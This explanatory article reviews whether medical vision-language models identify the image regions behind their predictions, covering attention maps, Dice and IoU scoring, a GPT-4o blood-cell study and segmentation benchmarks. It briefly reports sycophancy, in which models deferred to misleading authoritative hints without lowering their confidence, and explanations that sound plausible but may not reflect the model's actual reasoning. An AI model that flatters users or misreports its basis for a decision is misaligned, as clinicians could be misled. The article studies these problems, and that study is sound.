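# Do vision-language models localise the image regions behind their predictions? Segmentation and decision evidence in medical images

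## How a vision-language model reads a medical image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a blood cell and asked its type, the model writes a name and, on request, adds reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4o is a general-purpose VLM, and Google's MedGemma is a medical one. MedGemma's developers tuned the part that processes images on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and texts, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025). Some VLMs can also mark places in an image, for instance by drawing a box around a shadow on a lung or colouring in the nucleus of a cell.

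A doctor reading the model's diagnosis may want to know which part of the image led to it. An accurate outline of a structure in the image does not settle this. In *Illusion of competence*, Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o could colour in nuclei and granules but did not reliably mark the regions relevant to its own classification of the cell.

### Cells and chest X-rays

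White blood cells are a convenient first case because their parts have names and fairly clear borders. The nucleus holds the cell's DNA and takes up dye strongly, so it stands out as a dark shape under the microscope. The cytoplasm is everything between the nucleus and the cell's outer edge. Granules are small grains in the cytoplasm, filled with substances that the cell releases in an immune response.

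Pathologists identify a white blood cell largely from these parts. In *WBCAtt+*, Tsutsui, Pang and colleagues (2026) labelled 10,298 images of healthy white blood cells with 11 features that pathologists use. Three of the five common types have prominent granules, which look pink in neutrophils, red in eosinophils and purple in basophils. For these types, granule type and colour correlated most strongly with the cell's label. Lymphocytes and monocytes lack such granules, and the nucleus matters more for identifying them. A nucleus that is large relative to the cytoplasm correlated with the lymphocyte label at 0.91, and an indented nucleus correlated with the monocyte label at 0.73.

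*New segmentation and feature extraction algorithm for classification of white blood cells* describes the cytoplasm as harder to outline than the nucleus, with less accurate results. So a model can outline the nucleus of an eosinophil well and still leave out the granules in the cytoplasm, which are the cell's main identifying feature.

In a chest X-ray, a finding is a visible sign that a radiologist would put in the report, such as a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) or a consolidation (lung tissue whose air spaces have filled with fluid or other material). The same finding can support different diagnoses. A consolidation, for example, can indicate pneumonia or bleeding into the lung. Some findings are also hard to mark with a box. A pneumothorax occupies a specific region, but radiologists identify an enlarged heart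 by comparing its width with that of the chest, so part of the evidence lies at the edges of the chest, outside any box around the heart.

### From pixels to words

MedGemma follows the design of Google's Gemma 3, which can serve as a typical example. Given an image of a single eosinophil, the software resizes it to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, and a final linear step converts the remaining 256 vectors to the language model's format. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives these figures for Gemma 3. The 256 vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model alongside the question's tokens, which stand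 for words or pieces of words.

The language decoder passes all these tokens through a stack of layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter version) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes one token, adds it to its input and repeats until the answer is complete. In *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), for example, MedGemma answers a multiple-choice question by writing the name of a disease class, and a program extracts the label from that text.

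A vision-language model can also produce boxes as text. Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned to locate anatomy from chest X-rays annotated with boxes, and that writes a box's position as a string of coordinates. The decoder produces these coordinates because training rewarded it for matching such boxes. Nothing in the procedure requires the coordinates to mark the patches that influenced a diagnosis the model gave a sentence earlier.

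The way patches are combined into tokens affects how an answer can be traced back to a place in the image. Each image token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, and a single granule can be smaller than that. Because the model averages vectors rather than raw colours, information about the granule may well survive, but no token represents the granule alone. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed input size can make small objects disappear, and describes a remedy that cuts the image into crops and enlarges each one.

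Image tokens can also carry information from outside their own patches. The encoder lets patches exchange information, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Gemma 3 lets image tokens do so again inside the decoder. A token over the nucleus can therefore carry information about granules on the far side of the cell. If the decoder takes that information from the nucleus token, a map of where it read will highlight the nucleus.

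Vision-language models differ in how they process images. MedGemma 1.5 takes up to 85 slices of a CT or MRI scan at 256 tokens each, for a maximum of 21,760 tokens. One of the models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no image encoder and feeds patches of 48 × 48 pixels to the language model after a single matrix multiplication. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o handles images, so outside researchers can test its answers but cannot follow these steps inside the model.

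### The attention readout

The decoder draws on the image tokens through attention, the operation that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the design that most language models now use. At the position where the next word will appear, the model computes a vector called a query, q. Every token j in the input supplies two vectors of its own, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The model compares the query with each key, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights αⱼ that are positive and add up to one:

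αⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The sum runs over text and image tokens, and its visual part adds up each patch's value multiplied by its weight. The weights determine which patches the model draws on, and the values determine what information it takes from them. In *Beyond Attention Maps*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) swapped the weights and the values separately between paired scans of the same patient, and found that swapping the values changed the answers more than swapping the weights.

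An attention map shows only the attention weights. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes one for each layer by taking the weights from the last token of the question to every image token, averaging them over the layer's "heads" (parallel copies of the attention operation), and laying the result out as a grid over the image. A decoder with 34 layers therefore produces 34 maps for one answer. These maps may differ, so anyone who shows a single heatmap has chosen a layer or a way of averaging the maps.

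A bright patch can also contribute very little. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The first adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output and the second adds one of length 0.4, five times as long, although the map shows the first patch as four times as bright. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, an earlier language model that handles only text. Punctuation and separator marks received large weights, but their vectors were so short that they added little to the output. Although this finding is about text, attention combines image tokens using the same formula.

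### Five meanings of localisation

Papers on medical VLMs use "localisation" and "grounding" for at least five different things.

1. Outlining a named structure. The user names the nucleus and the model marks the pixels that belong to it. This is segmentation, and the result is a mask.
2. Marking a finding. The user asks where the pneumothorax is, or whether there is one, and the model draws a box. This takes medical knowledge as well as a sense of place. Liu and colleagues call the knowledge of what to look for semantic grounding, and keep it apart from the ability to find and interpret the right region.
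3. Attending to a region. The model gives the tokens there large attention weights while it produces its answer.
4. Stating which region mattered. The model writes a reason, or colours in an area, when someone asks what its decision rested on.
5. Depending on a region. The answer changes when that part of the image changes. Researchers establish this by intervening, for example by covering the region (occlusion) or by editing it realistically (a counterfactual edit). A region that passes such a test is decision-relevant.

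Five ways of testing a vision-language model on the same cell can give five different results. Suppose a model correctly identifies an eosinophil. It traces both lobes of the nucleus almost perfectly when asked to segment it, but boxes a small hole in the cytoplasm when asked to mark anything unusual. Its attention map is brightest over a neighbouring red blood cell. When asked for its reasons, it writes that the two-lobed nucleus was decisive. Yet its answer changes to "neutrophil" when a researcher recolours only the granules, from red to pink, while blurring the nucleus has no effect. These results are compatible, but only the recolouring and blurring test what the answer depended on.

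Real models' explanations can also differ from what their answers depend on. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object at a time from everyday photographs, then measured how far the answer probabilities of eight VLMs shifted and checked whether the models' written explanations mentioned the object. The explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had shifted the answer probabilities a great deal, and mentioned others whose removal had hardly changed them. A manual check of 141 cases found 88% of the edits correct. Redrawing the image without removing anything produced smaller shifts, so editing artefacts alone do not account for the result.

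### Scoring an outline

To score a mask or a box, researchers compare it with an expert region, meaning one that a clinician drew. Suppose that the true nucleus covers 100 pixels, the model's mask covers 90, and the two share 80. The model has missed 20 pixels of nucleus and wrongly included 10 from outside it. Four measures are in common use:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
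| Precision | overlap ÷ predicted area | 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89 |
| Recall | overlap ÷ true area | 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | overlap ÷ (true + predicted − overlap) | 80 ÷ 110 = 0.73 |
| Dice | 2 × overlap ÷ (true + predicted) | 160 ÷ 190 = 0.84 |

All four run from 0 to 1. Dice and IoU always rank two masks in the same order, since Dice equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), but Dice is higher when the masks overlap only partly. A Dice of 0.84 in one paper and an IoU of 0.73 in another can describe the same mask.

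Precision and recall show whether an outline covers too much or misses part of the target. In one case study in *RadSight* (2026), the expert box around a pneumothorax covers about 2% of the image. The model Hulu-Med drew a box covering about 32% of it. That box contains the whole expert box, so its recall is 1, but its precision and IoU are both about 0.06. The box from RadSight, the paper's own model, also contains the whole expert box but has an IoU of about 0.83. RadSight's developers picked the case, so it is more useful for illustrating the measures than for comparing the models.

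Experts do not agree perfectly either, which limits how much a score near 1 can mean. Tsutsui and colleagues had different annotators prepare masks for the same 2,000 cell images, and the average IoU between the masks was 0.946. In that project annotators mostly corrected drafts from a trained network, and a shared draft would raise the agreement.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An overlap score suits segmentation, where the expert's mask is the right answer by definition, but it is a much weaker test of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that papers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A model trained to imitate human explanations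 will tend to produce plausible text, but the text may not be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot see the model's reasoning, so they rate an explanation by how well it fits their own. Comparing an explanation with reference answers that people supply has the same problem. An attention map that closely overlaps a pathologist's outline of the granules is plausible, but the model may not have used the granules. A map that misses them may still be faithful if the model relied on something else, such as the stain in the background. For maps that score parts of the input, the tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe work by erasure. If the highest-scoring parts mattered, removing them should change the answer, and removing the lowest-scoring parts should not.

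They point out that erasure also has a weakness, because it assumes that each part of the input contributes independently. A model might be able to recognise an eosinophil from either its granules or its two-lobed nucleus. Hiding one of them would then not change the prediction, even though the model uses both.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so there will always be some input where the two don't match. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. By that standard, an attention map might be a fair guide to a model's answers on chest X-rays but a poor one on blood cells, so researchers would have to test it on each.

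## The blood-cell study: outlining nuclei and explaining a classification

Kukuljan and colleagues ran several of these tests on blood cells in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in July 2026. They had seven models classify cells, then asked some of the models to explain their answers and had GPT-4o paint the parts of the cell. The classification scores come first here because they show how far the models' answers reflected the cell's appearance.

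### How well the models classified cells

Four of the seven models are general-purpose: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 and a small version of DeepSeek-VL2. The other three, LLaVA-Med, CONCH and BiomedCLIP, learned from biomedical images and captions. CONCH and BiomedCLIP do not write answers, so for these two the researchers measured the similarity between the image's vector and each candidate label's vector.

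The main test used the Acevedo collection, 17,092 blood-smear images of 11 cell types. Besides mature white cells, it includes platelets (cell fragments that help blood to clot), erythroblasts (immature red cells) and several stages of immature neutrophil. Two further datasets contain bone marrow cells and cervical cells. In a fourth, WBCAtt, the task is to identify features of the cell, such as the shape of its nucleus or the colour of its granules. The researchers drew up to 50 test images per class and gave the model a list of permitted answers. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only the image and the list. In the few-shot condition, it first received one labelled example of each class.

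The score is a weighted F1. For a single cell type, F1 applies the Dice formula to cells instead of pixels. It is twice the number of cells correctly given that label, divided by the sum of the number of cells of that type and the number given the label. The weighted version averages F1 over all types, weighting each by its share pᵢ of the test set. A model that guesses each type at random with probability pᵢ has an expected score of Σ pᵢ², which is 1/11, or about 0.09, for 11 equally common types.

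| | Blood cells | Bone marrow cells | Cervical cells | Cell features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0, zero-shot | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.0, few-shot | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Specialised model | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The figures in the last row come from the papers that introduced the datasets. Only the bone marrow figure is a weighted F1; the others are accuracies and an F1 averaged differently. But the gaps are too wide to be explained by the choice of measure.

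The other five models scored between 0.02 and 0.10 on blood cells without examples. A score below chance usually means that a model repeats one or two labels. A model that called every cell a segmented neutrophil, the mature form with a lobed nucleus, would score about 0.015. LLaVA-Med, which scored 0.02, labelled cells as either segmented neutrophils or band neutrophils, the stage just before. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly chose between lymphocytes and segmented neutrophils. These two types make up over 75% of the white cells in normal blood but are only two of the 11 classes in the test, so Kukuljan and colleagues suspect that the models defaulted to common cell types. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the normal count of segmented neutrophils, its answer of 1,500 to 8,000 per cubic millimetre nearly matched the reference range of 1,600 to 8,000.

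The last column of the table matters most for explanations because it covers the features that a good explanation would cite, such as whether the cell has granules and whether its nucleus is indented. None of the seven models beat chance on these features without examples, though chance is high because many of the features have only two possible values, one of which is often much more common.

GPT-4o improved a great deal when the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled Acevedo images. Its score on blood cells rose to 0.55 with 10 images per type and 0.74 with 100, then levelled off. They compared it with DinoBloom, a far smaller image model trained on more than 380,000 white blood cell images, none from the Acevedo collection. With a small network trained on top to output the label, DinoBloom reached 0.79 with 10 images per type and 0.87 with 100.

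DinoBloom and GPT-4o both did worse on cells from another source, the Munich Leukemia Laboratory, scoring 0.54 and 0.50 respectively after training on 200 images per type. The size of this 0.04 gap is uncertain, because it is given as 0.09 in the statistical comparison in the supplement to Kukuljan and colleagues' paper.

### Sharing out 100 points

DinoBloom outputs only a label, whereas a vision-language model can also give reasons. Kukuljan and colleagues tested the reasons given by the standard GPT-4o, the GPT-4o version fine-tuned on 200 images per type, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.2.

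The researchers first asked each model to name the type of each of 549 blood cells and to divide 100 points among 19 features according to how much each had contributed to its decision. The features included the shape of the nucleus, the pattern of its chromatin (the packed DNA that gives the nucleus its texture) and the type of granules. They also included the cell's surroundings and the technical quality of the image, so a model could in principle assign points to something irrelevant to the diagnosis. For each model, the researchers averaged the points over the cells it had classified correctly.

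All the models gave the shape of the nucleus a high score. Some of the other features they scored highly are also ones an expert would look at, such as the division of the nucleus into lobes for segmented neutrophils and cell size for platelets. But granules, the main identifying feature of eosinophils, did not consistently score high for that cell. The models also assigned importance to nucleoli, which are small bodies inside a nucleus, when classifying platelets, which have no nucleus.

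Kukuljan and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations are incomplete and do not fully capture expert reasoning. This conclusion concerns how plausible the explanations are to experts, not how faithfully they reflect the models' decisions. If a model recognised eosinophils by their chromatin, giving the granules few points would be faithful. Even the platelet result is ambiguous, because the absence of nucleoli could count as evidence for a platelet. One could test faithfulness by altering one feature in the image at a time and checking whether the answer shifts more for features with many points than for features with few. The study did not include such a test.

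Averaging over correct answers is also a problem for the weakest model, Llama 3.2, which scored 0.10 on these cells, barely above chance. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky, so its points for those cells may not reflect any visual evidence.

### Written reasons and one expert's ratings

The researchers also prompted the models to explain their classifications in words, including which parts of the cell they had considered, how certain they were and which other labels could be correct.

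Michele Buck, a specialist in the appearance of cells and one of the paper's authors, then rated explanations from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four. The sample contained ten cells of each type, five that the model had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. Buck did not know beforehand which were which, but classified each cell before reading the model's explanation, and so could often have told whether the model agreed. The scale ran from 1 (excellent) to 5 (misleading or completely incorrect).

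Explanations of correct classifications averaged 1.1, with hardly any spread. Explanations of incorrect classifications averaged 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and Buck rated 30% of them as poor or misleading. In one case the model described a metamyelocyte's kidney-shaped nucleus as segmented, and in another it described an eosinophil's granules as fine and non-eosinophilic.

The 30% figure in the paper's abstract also means that about 70% of the explanations for wrong labels were rated fair or better. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned model mostly confused cell types that look alike, so a description of one fits the other in most respects. Myelocytes and metamyelocytes, for example, are successive stages of the same developing cell.

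Kukuljan and colleagues suspect that the model often wrote a textbook description of whichever cell type it had predicted. Such a description can earn a very good rating without being faithful. A program that never received the image could print the haematology textbook entry for the predicted label. For a correctly classified eosinophil, it would print that the nucleus has two lobes and that large red granules fill the cytoplasm. An expert would find every statement true of a typical eosinophil and might well rate the description excellent. If the cell were really a lymphocyte, the expert would mark the same entry down because the cell has a round nucleus and none of those granules. If the cell were a close relative of the predicted type, the rating would fall somewhere in between.

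This program would get high ratings for correct labels and lower, more scattered ratings for wrong ones, which is the pattern in Buck's ratings. Yet the program's text doesn't depend on how the classifier produced the label, since the program would print the same entry whether the classifier had used the granules, the nucleus or the background colour.

The way the researchers trained GPT-4o gives some support to this suspicion. Each training example in the supplement by Kukuljan and colleagues consists of an image, a question and the name of a cell type, so the training rewarded only correct labels. It must have changed how the model used the image, since the score rose from 0.22 to about 0.74, but nothing in it trained the model to change its written explanations to match.

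Llama 3.2's response was a particularly clear example of textbook prose. Prompted only for a label, the model wrote five numbered points, nearly all about what blood cells look like in general, including the size of monocytes and the granule colours of eosinophils and basophils. It described little of the image itself beyond dark-stained nuclei and, at the end, a lobed nucleus behind dark granules, which it cited as signs of a basophil.

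The ratings would also fit if the fine-tuned model had misread the eosinophil's granules as fine and colourless, and misclassified the cell for that reason. Its explanation would then faithfully reflect its decision, even though it described the cell incorrectly. GPT-4o's below-chance score on cell features shows that misreadings were common, at least before fine-tuning.

Two controls could help distinguish these accounts. Researchers could have a model write descriptions from the predicted labels, without the images, and see whether an expert rates them lower. They could also use correctly classified but unusual cells, such as an eosinophil with a three-lobed nucleus. A model that repeats the textbook description would write that the nucleus has two lobes. Kukuljan and colleagues ran neither control, so their ratings show that the explanations were often plausible, but not where they came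 from.

### Stated confidence

Standard GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.2 sounded about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right, so their wording would give a doctor little warning of an error. The researchers had GPT-4o rate each statement of certainty on a scale from 1 (very confident) to 5 (very unconfident). Standard GPT-4o averaged 2.05 when it was right and 2.08 when it was wrong, and the differences for Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.2 were similarly small.

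The fine-tuned GPT-4o did slightly better, with averages of 1.63 and 1.87 and a correlation of 0.20 between confidence and correctness. It had also become more confident overall, including about its mistakes. Its confidence had almost no correlation (−0.01) with Buck's ratings of the quality of its explanations.

The problem also occurs outside blood-cell images. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes models that received misleading hints about dental and jaw cases. When the hint seemed to come from an authority, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

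### Painting the nucleus and granules

To test segmentation, Kukuljan and colleagues used three successive prompts asking GPT-4o to paint the nucleus blue, if present, then the granules green, if present, and finally the whole white blood cell pink and all red blood cells purple. They tried the same with Gemini 2.0, but it failed to produce meaningful images, so the evidence that vision-language models "could segment" blood cells comes only from GPT-4o.

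Kukuljan and colleagues judged the results by eye and found them good where the cell had a clear nucleus and clear granules. Their supplement shows GPT-4o's errors. The model painted granules in monocytes, which typically have none, and a nucleus in platelets, which have none. It also failed to paint the nucleus correctly in basophils, where coarse granules usually hide it.

The basophil error is understandable, since a person would also struggle to trace that nucleus. The errors on monocytes and platelets are more revealing because the model painted a structure that these cells lack, even though the instruction left it to decide whether the structure was there. It seems to have drawn what the instruction named, much as a textbook description lists the features a label implies. Testing only cells that have the structure would miss this fault.

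The researchers did the painting in ChatGPT because the programming interface they used for the other tests could not return images. They submitted the paper on 27 June 2025 but did not date the painting sessions, so it is uncertain which image generator ChatGPT used. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), a generator built into GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default on 25 March, with access through the programming interface due some weeks later. Android Authority reported that it replaced DALL·E 3, an older and separate model. If the researchers did the painting in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT probably used the new generator.

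That generator takes an image as input and transforms it, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). The full text of the addendum describes the new generator as autoregressive, which means that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. DALL·E, by contrast, is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines the whole picture step by step.

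So ChatGPT would have returned a newly drawn picture of the cell with a blue nucleus, not a mask over the original pixels. The redrawn nucleus might be slightly larger than the real one or in a slightly different place. To compute a Dice or IoU score, one would first have to align the two pictures and extract the blue area. Kukuljan and colleagues report no overlap score and do not state how many cells GPT-4o painted.

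### The missing result

According to the paper's abstract, the models can paint in this way but fail to identify the image regions relevant to their own classifications. The paper contains very little evidence for that failure.

According to the methods section, the researchers also asked GPT-4o to highlight the parts of the cell that were relevant to the classification. The results section covers the painting of nuclei and granules and the model's stated confidence, but it contains no score, count or example for this request. The supplement by Kukuljan and colleagues lists the three painting prompts word for word, and none includes a request to highlight relevant parts. Its figure of painted cells shows only nuclei, granules and whole cells.

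The abstract of an earlier version of the study, the 2025 preprint *Domain specific models outperform large vision language models on cytomorphology tasks*, does not report the result either. It describes the models' visual-language grounding as unreliable because the features they mention often do not match the cell. This finding is about written descriptions, and the abstract mentions neither segmentation nor image regions. The claim about regions may well be true, and the researchers may have seen failures that they did not publish, but a reader cannot check how often GPT-4o highlighted the wrong part or what counted as wrong.

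Another weakness of the contrast is that its two sides come from different versions of the model. The standard GPT-4o painted the nuclei in ChatGPT, while the version fine-tuned on blood cells wrote the explanations that Buck rated. The study has no case in which the same model outlined a nucleus well and then pointed to the wrong evidence for classifying that cell.

The results do support the narrower conclusion that being able to outline the nucleus was evidently not enough to identify the cell. GPT-4o could paint clear nuclei acceptably, but without training or examples it classified blood cells with an F1 of only 0.22.

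Identifying the regions behind a prediction takes an intervention such as occlusion. Even a published score for the highlighted regions would therefore not have shown whether the model relied on them if the score rested on an expert's judgement. Researchers already use occlusion on dedicated classifiers. *Image-based explainable artificial intelligence accurately identifies myelodysplastic neoplasms* (2025) describes networks that use bone marrow smears to distinguish between two kinds of blood cancer and healthy donors. Occlusion showed that the networks relied heavily on structures in the nucleus, including some that doctors do not usually use to recognise myelodysplastic neoplasms.

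### Newer models on blood cells

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were no longer current when the study appeared. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PBSBench*, tested GPT-4o again alongside two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They also trained their own vision-language model, PBS-VL, on blood smears. The table gives the share of correct answers on cell images from three public datasets not used to train PBS-VL.

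| Question type | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | PBS-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| True or false | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Fill in the blank, exact wording | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Fill in the blank, partial match | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o scored 0.22 in the earlier study but has the highest multiple-choice score of the three models here, so the difference must lie largely in the questions. Only 147 of these 4,495 questions ask for the cell type. Most ask about the cell's appearance or abnormalities, and 654 test background knowledge that a model may be able to supply without using the image. High scores on these questions therefore do not show that general-purpose models have nearly mastered blood cells.

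The reference answers are also a problem because Wang and colleagues derived them from captions by GPT-4o, which had received each cell's type along with its image. Human reviewers found 94% of 200 sampled captions acceptable, but a textbook description of a correctly labelled cell would usually pass too. Some questions may therefore reward a model for knowing what a cell type generally looks like. GPT-4o may also have an advantage on questions based on its own captions.

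The true-or-false scores are also hard to interpret, because most of the statements may have had the same correct answer. Quilt-LLaVA, an older pathology model, scored 0.97 on them but only 0.39 on multiple choice, which would make sense if the model favoured that answer.

All three general-purpose models did poorly when they had to supply the words themselves. Requiring exact wording is harsh on models that tend to write long answers, but they scored below 0.3 even when partial matches counted.

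*Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models*, from April 2026, also found that blood cells remained difficult. General-purpose models exceeded 90% accuracy on images of urine samples without special training. On blood smears, they improved only with more elaborate prompts, such as instructions to reason step by step, or with training specific to the field. Repeating the question corrected some errors on urine samples but had little effect on blood cells. The paper attributes this to limits in what the models perceive. If that is right, some of the mistaken descriptions in the study by Kukuljan and colleagues may come from the model misreading the cell rather than recalling a textbook description.

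## How models outline structures, and what an accurate outline shows

GPT-4o's painted nuclei were reported without overlap scores, but researchers have measured how well many other systems outline nuclei, organs and lesions. A system built around a vision-language model can produce a mask in four main ways, which differ in how much of the outlining is done by the network that also gives the diagnosis. The more of it that network does, the more an accurate mask can reveal about the network.

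### Four ways to produce a mask

The model can write the position as text, as MedGemma 1.5 does with its boxes. Text4Seg, a general-purpose model, writes the mask itself as a sequence of tokens. The outline and the diagnosis then come from the same image encoder and decoder, with the same parameters. But the attention weights change with every token, so the outline and the diagnosis can still draw on different patches.

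LISA, a general-purpose system that Lai and colleagues presented in 2024, introduced a special token for segmentation. Several medical systems have adopted the design, including the one that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *MedPixel*. When a user asks for an outline of the liver, the language model writes a short reply containing the special token. The software takes the vector h that the model has computed for that token, and a small trained layer Φ converts it into a prompt for a mask decoder D:

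mask = D(F, Φ(h))

F stands for the image features, which come from SAM2's own image encoder rather than from the vision-language model. SAM2, a version of Meta's Segment Anything Model, also provides the mask decoder, which turns the vision-language model's prompt into a mask. The vision-language model uses the same encoder and decoder to produce the diagnosis and the prompt, but the diagnosis never passes through SAM2. *VividMed* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar design to attach masks to phrases in a radiology report. When its model writes "right lower lobe" between two bracket tokens, the vector at the closing bracket serves as the prompt for the mask.

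In a looser arrangement, the model passes a box to a separate segmenter. MedSAM, a medical version of the Segment Anything Model, was trained on about 1.57 million pairs of medical images and masks, and outlines the structure inside a box. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Pathology Co-pilot via Reasoning Enhanced Multimodal Large Language Model*, combined it with their pathology model SmartPath-R1, which writes the boxes as text. During training, SmartPath-R1's reward was the Dice score of MedSAM's mask plus a bonus for correct formatting. MedSAM shares no weights with SmartPath-R1 and receives only the boxes from it. SmartPath-R1 also has several sets of add-on weights, each trained for a group of tasks, and selects a set according to the wording of the request. A request to outline cells and a request to classify them may therefore run on partly different weights.

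An image generator can also repaint the picture, as ChatGPT did with the blood cells. In *SegBanana*, Liang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Nano Banana 2 a medical image and told it to segment a named target, then grouped the returned pixels by colour to obtain a mask. Models differ in how much the image generator shares with the part that answers questions. Some use one network to predict both text and image tokens, while others keep separate visual representations for understanding and generating images. Liang and colleagues could not trace what Nano Banana 2 shares because they used it through an outside company's interface. In the full SegBanana system, a Gemini 3.5 model writes the instructions, Nano Banana 2 only generates the images, and a critic model compares the results. If a user asked Gemini 3.5 for a diagnosis, the diagnosis and the mask would therefore come from different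 models.

### How accurate the masks are

The best systems outline structures accurately when the request names the structure and the images resemble the training data. The larger version of MedPixel reached an average Dice of 0.85 on 24,391 test images. BiomedParse, a segmentation model that takes an image and the name of a structure and returns only a mask, reached 0.80. Both were trained on other images from the same collection of datasets.

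MedPixel scored lower when it had to infer the target. It reached 0.67 on requests that describe an organ, for instance by its function, without naming it. This test covers a narrower range of targets than the main one, so the missing name may not explain the whole gap. On two outside benchmarks, the average Dice fell to 0.41 and 0.38. The second, U-MRG-14K, also has published scores for GPT-4o (0.05) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.14). MedSAM2 converted the positions these two models gave into masks. Neither model was current when Yang and colleagues reported the comparison in August 2026.

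Accuracy also varies with the type of image. In *SAM Meets VLM*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the special-token design. The smaller one scored 0.92 on photographs of skin lesions, 0.64 on CT scans and 0.15 on X-rays, where the larger one scored 0.29.

Results for nuclei range from almost complete failure to fairly good masks. The table gives Dice scores on two common tests. Xu and colleagues tested several models on CoNIC2022, a set of microscope images of colon tissue. The scores on TNBC, a set of breast cancer tissue images, come from Liang and colleagues and from Cao and colleagues.

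| System | How it makes the mask | CoNIC2022, by cell type | TNBC, all nuclei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Written boxes, then MedSAM | 0.036 | – |
| SmartPath-R1 | Written boxes, then MedSAM | 0.329 | – |
| BiomedParse | Dedicated segmenter | 0.287 | 0.118 |
| MedSAM3 | Dedicated segmenter | – | 0.682 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Repainting | – | 0.670 |
| SegBanana | Repeated repainting | – | 0.748 |
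| Cao and colleagues' smaller model | Special token, then SAM2 | – | 0.829 |

Qwen2.5-VL, the general-purpose model on which SmartPath-R1 builds (labelled "Qwen2.VL" in the SmartPath-R1 paper's tables), scored 0.036 on CoNIC2022, but this test requires more than outlining nuclei. Each request names one of six cell types, such as plasma cells or eosinophils. The model has to find the small nuclei of that type, tell them apart from the others and write a box around each one before MedSAM can trace them. The low score therefore does not by itself show that vision-language models cannot segment nuclei.

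The general-purpose and older pathology models failed at drawing boxes around nuclei, which left MedSAM with almost no usable boxes to work from. Xu and colleagues counted a box as correct if its IoU with an expert's box was at least 0.5. By that standard, Qwen2.5-VL and three other vision-language models had an average precision of 0.000 on CoNIC2022, against 0.252 for SmartPath-R1. This failure is therefore weak evidence about whether these models could trace the single large nucleus of a blood cell that fills the picture. On images of glands, which are much larger than nuclei, Qwen2.5-VL had a Dice of 0.32 and SmartPath-R1 0.83 with the same procedure.

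Finding nuclei and classifying them are different enough tasks that some researchers use a separate network for each. In *DeNuC* (2026), a small network finds the nuclei and passes their coordinates to a larger one, which classifies them. A low score on typed nuclei can reflect weakness in either finding or classifying them.

On TNBC, where the request is simply for nuclei, Liang and colleagues obtained a Dice of 0.67 from Nano Banana 2 without further training. That is close to MedSAM3, a segmenter adapted to medical images, and far above BiomedParse. Letting the system repaint and correct its masks raised the score to 0.75. Cao and colleagues' model scored higher than that, and also beat five networks that other researchers had trained on TNBC alone, which scored between 0.74 and 0.79. So a current image generator can segment nuclei in tissue moderately well, and a specially trained system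 can do it well. The premise holds for some combinations of model, image and request, but fails badly for others. GPT-4o's success on large, clearly stained blood cells doesn't show whether it holds for the crowded nuclei of a tissue slide.

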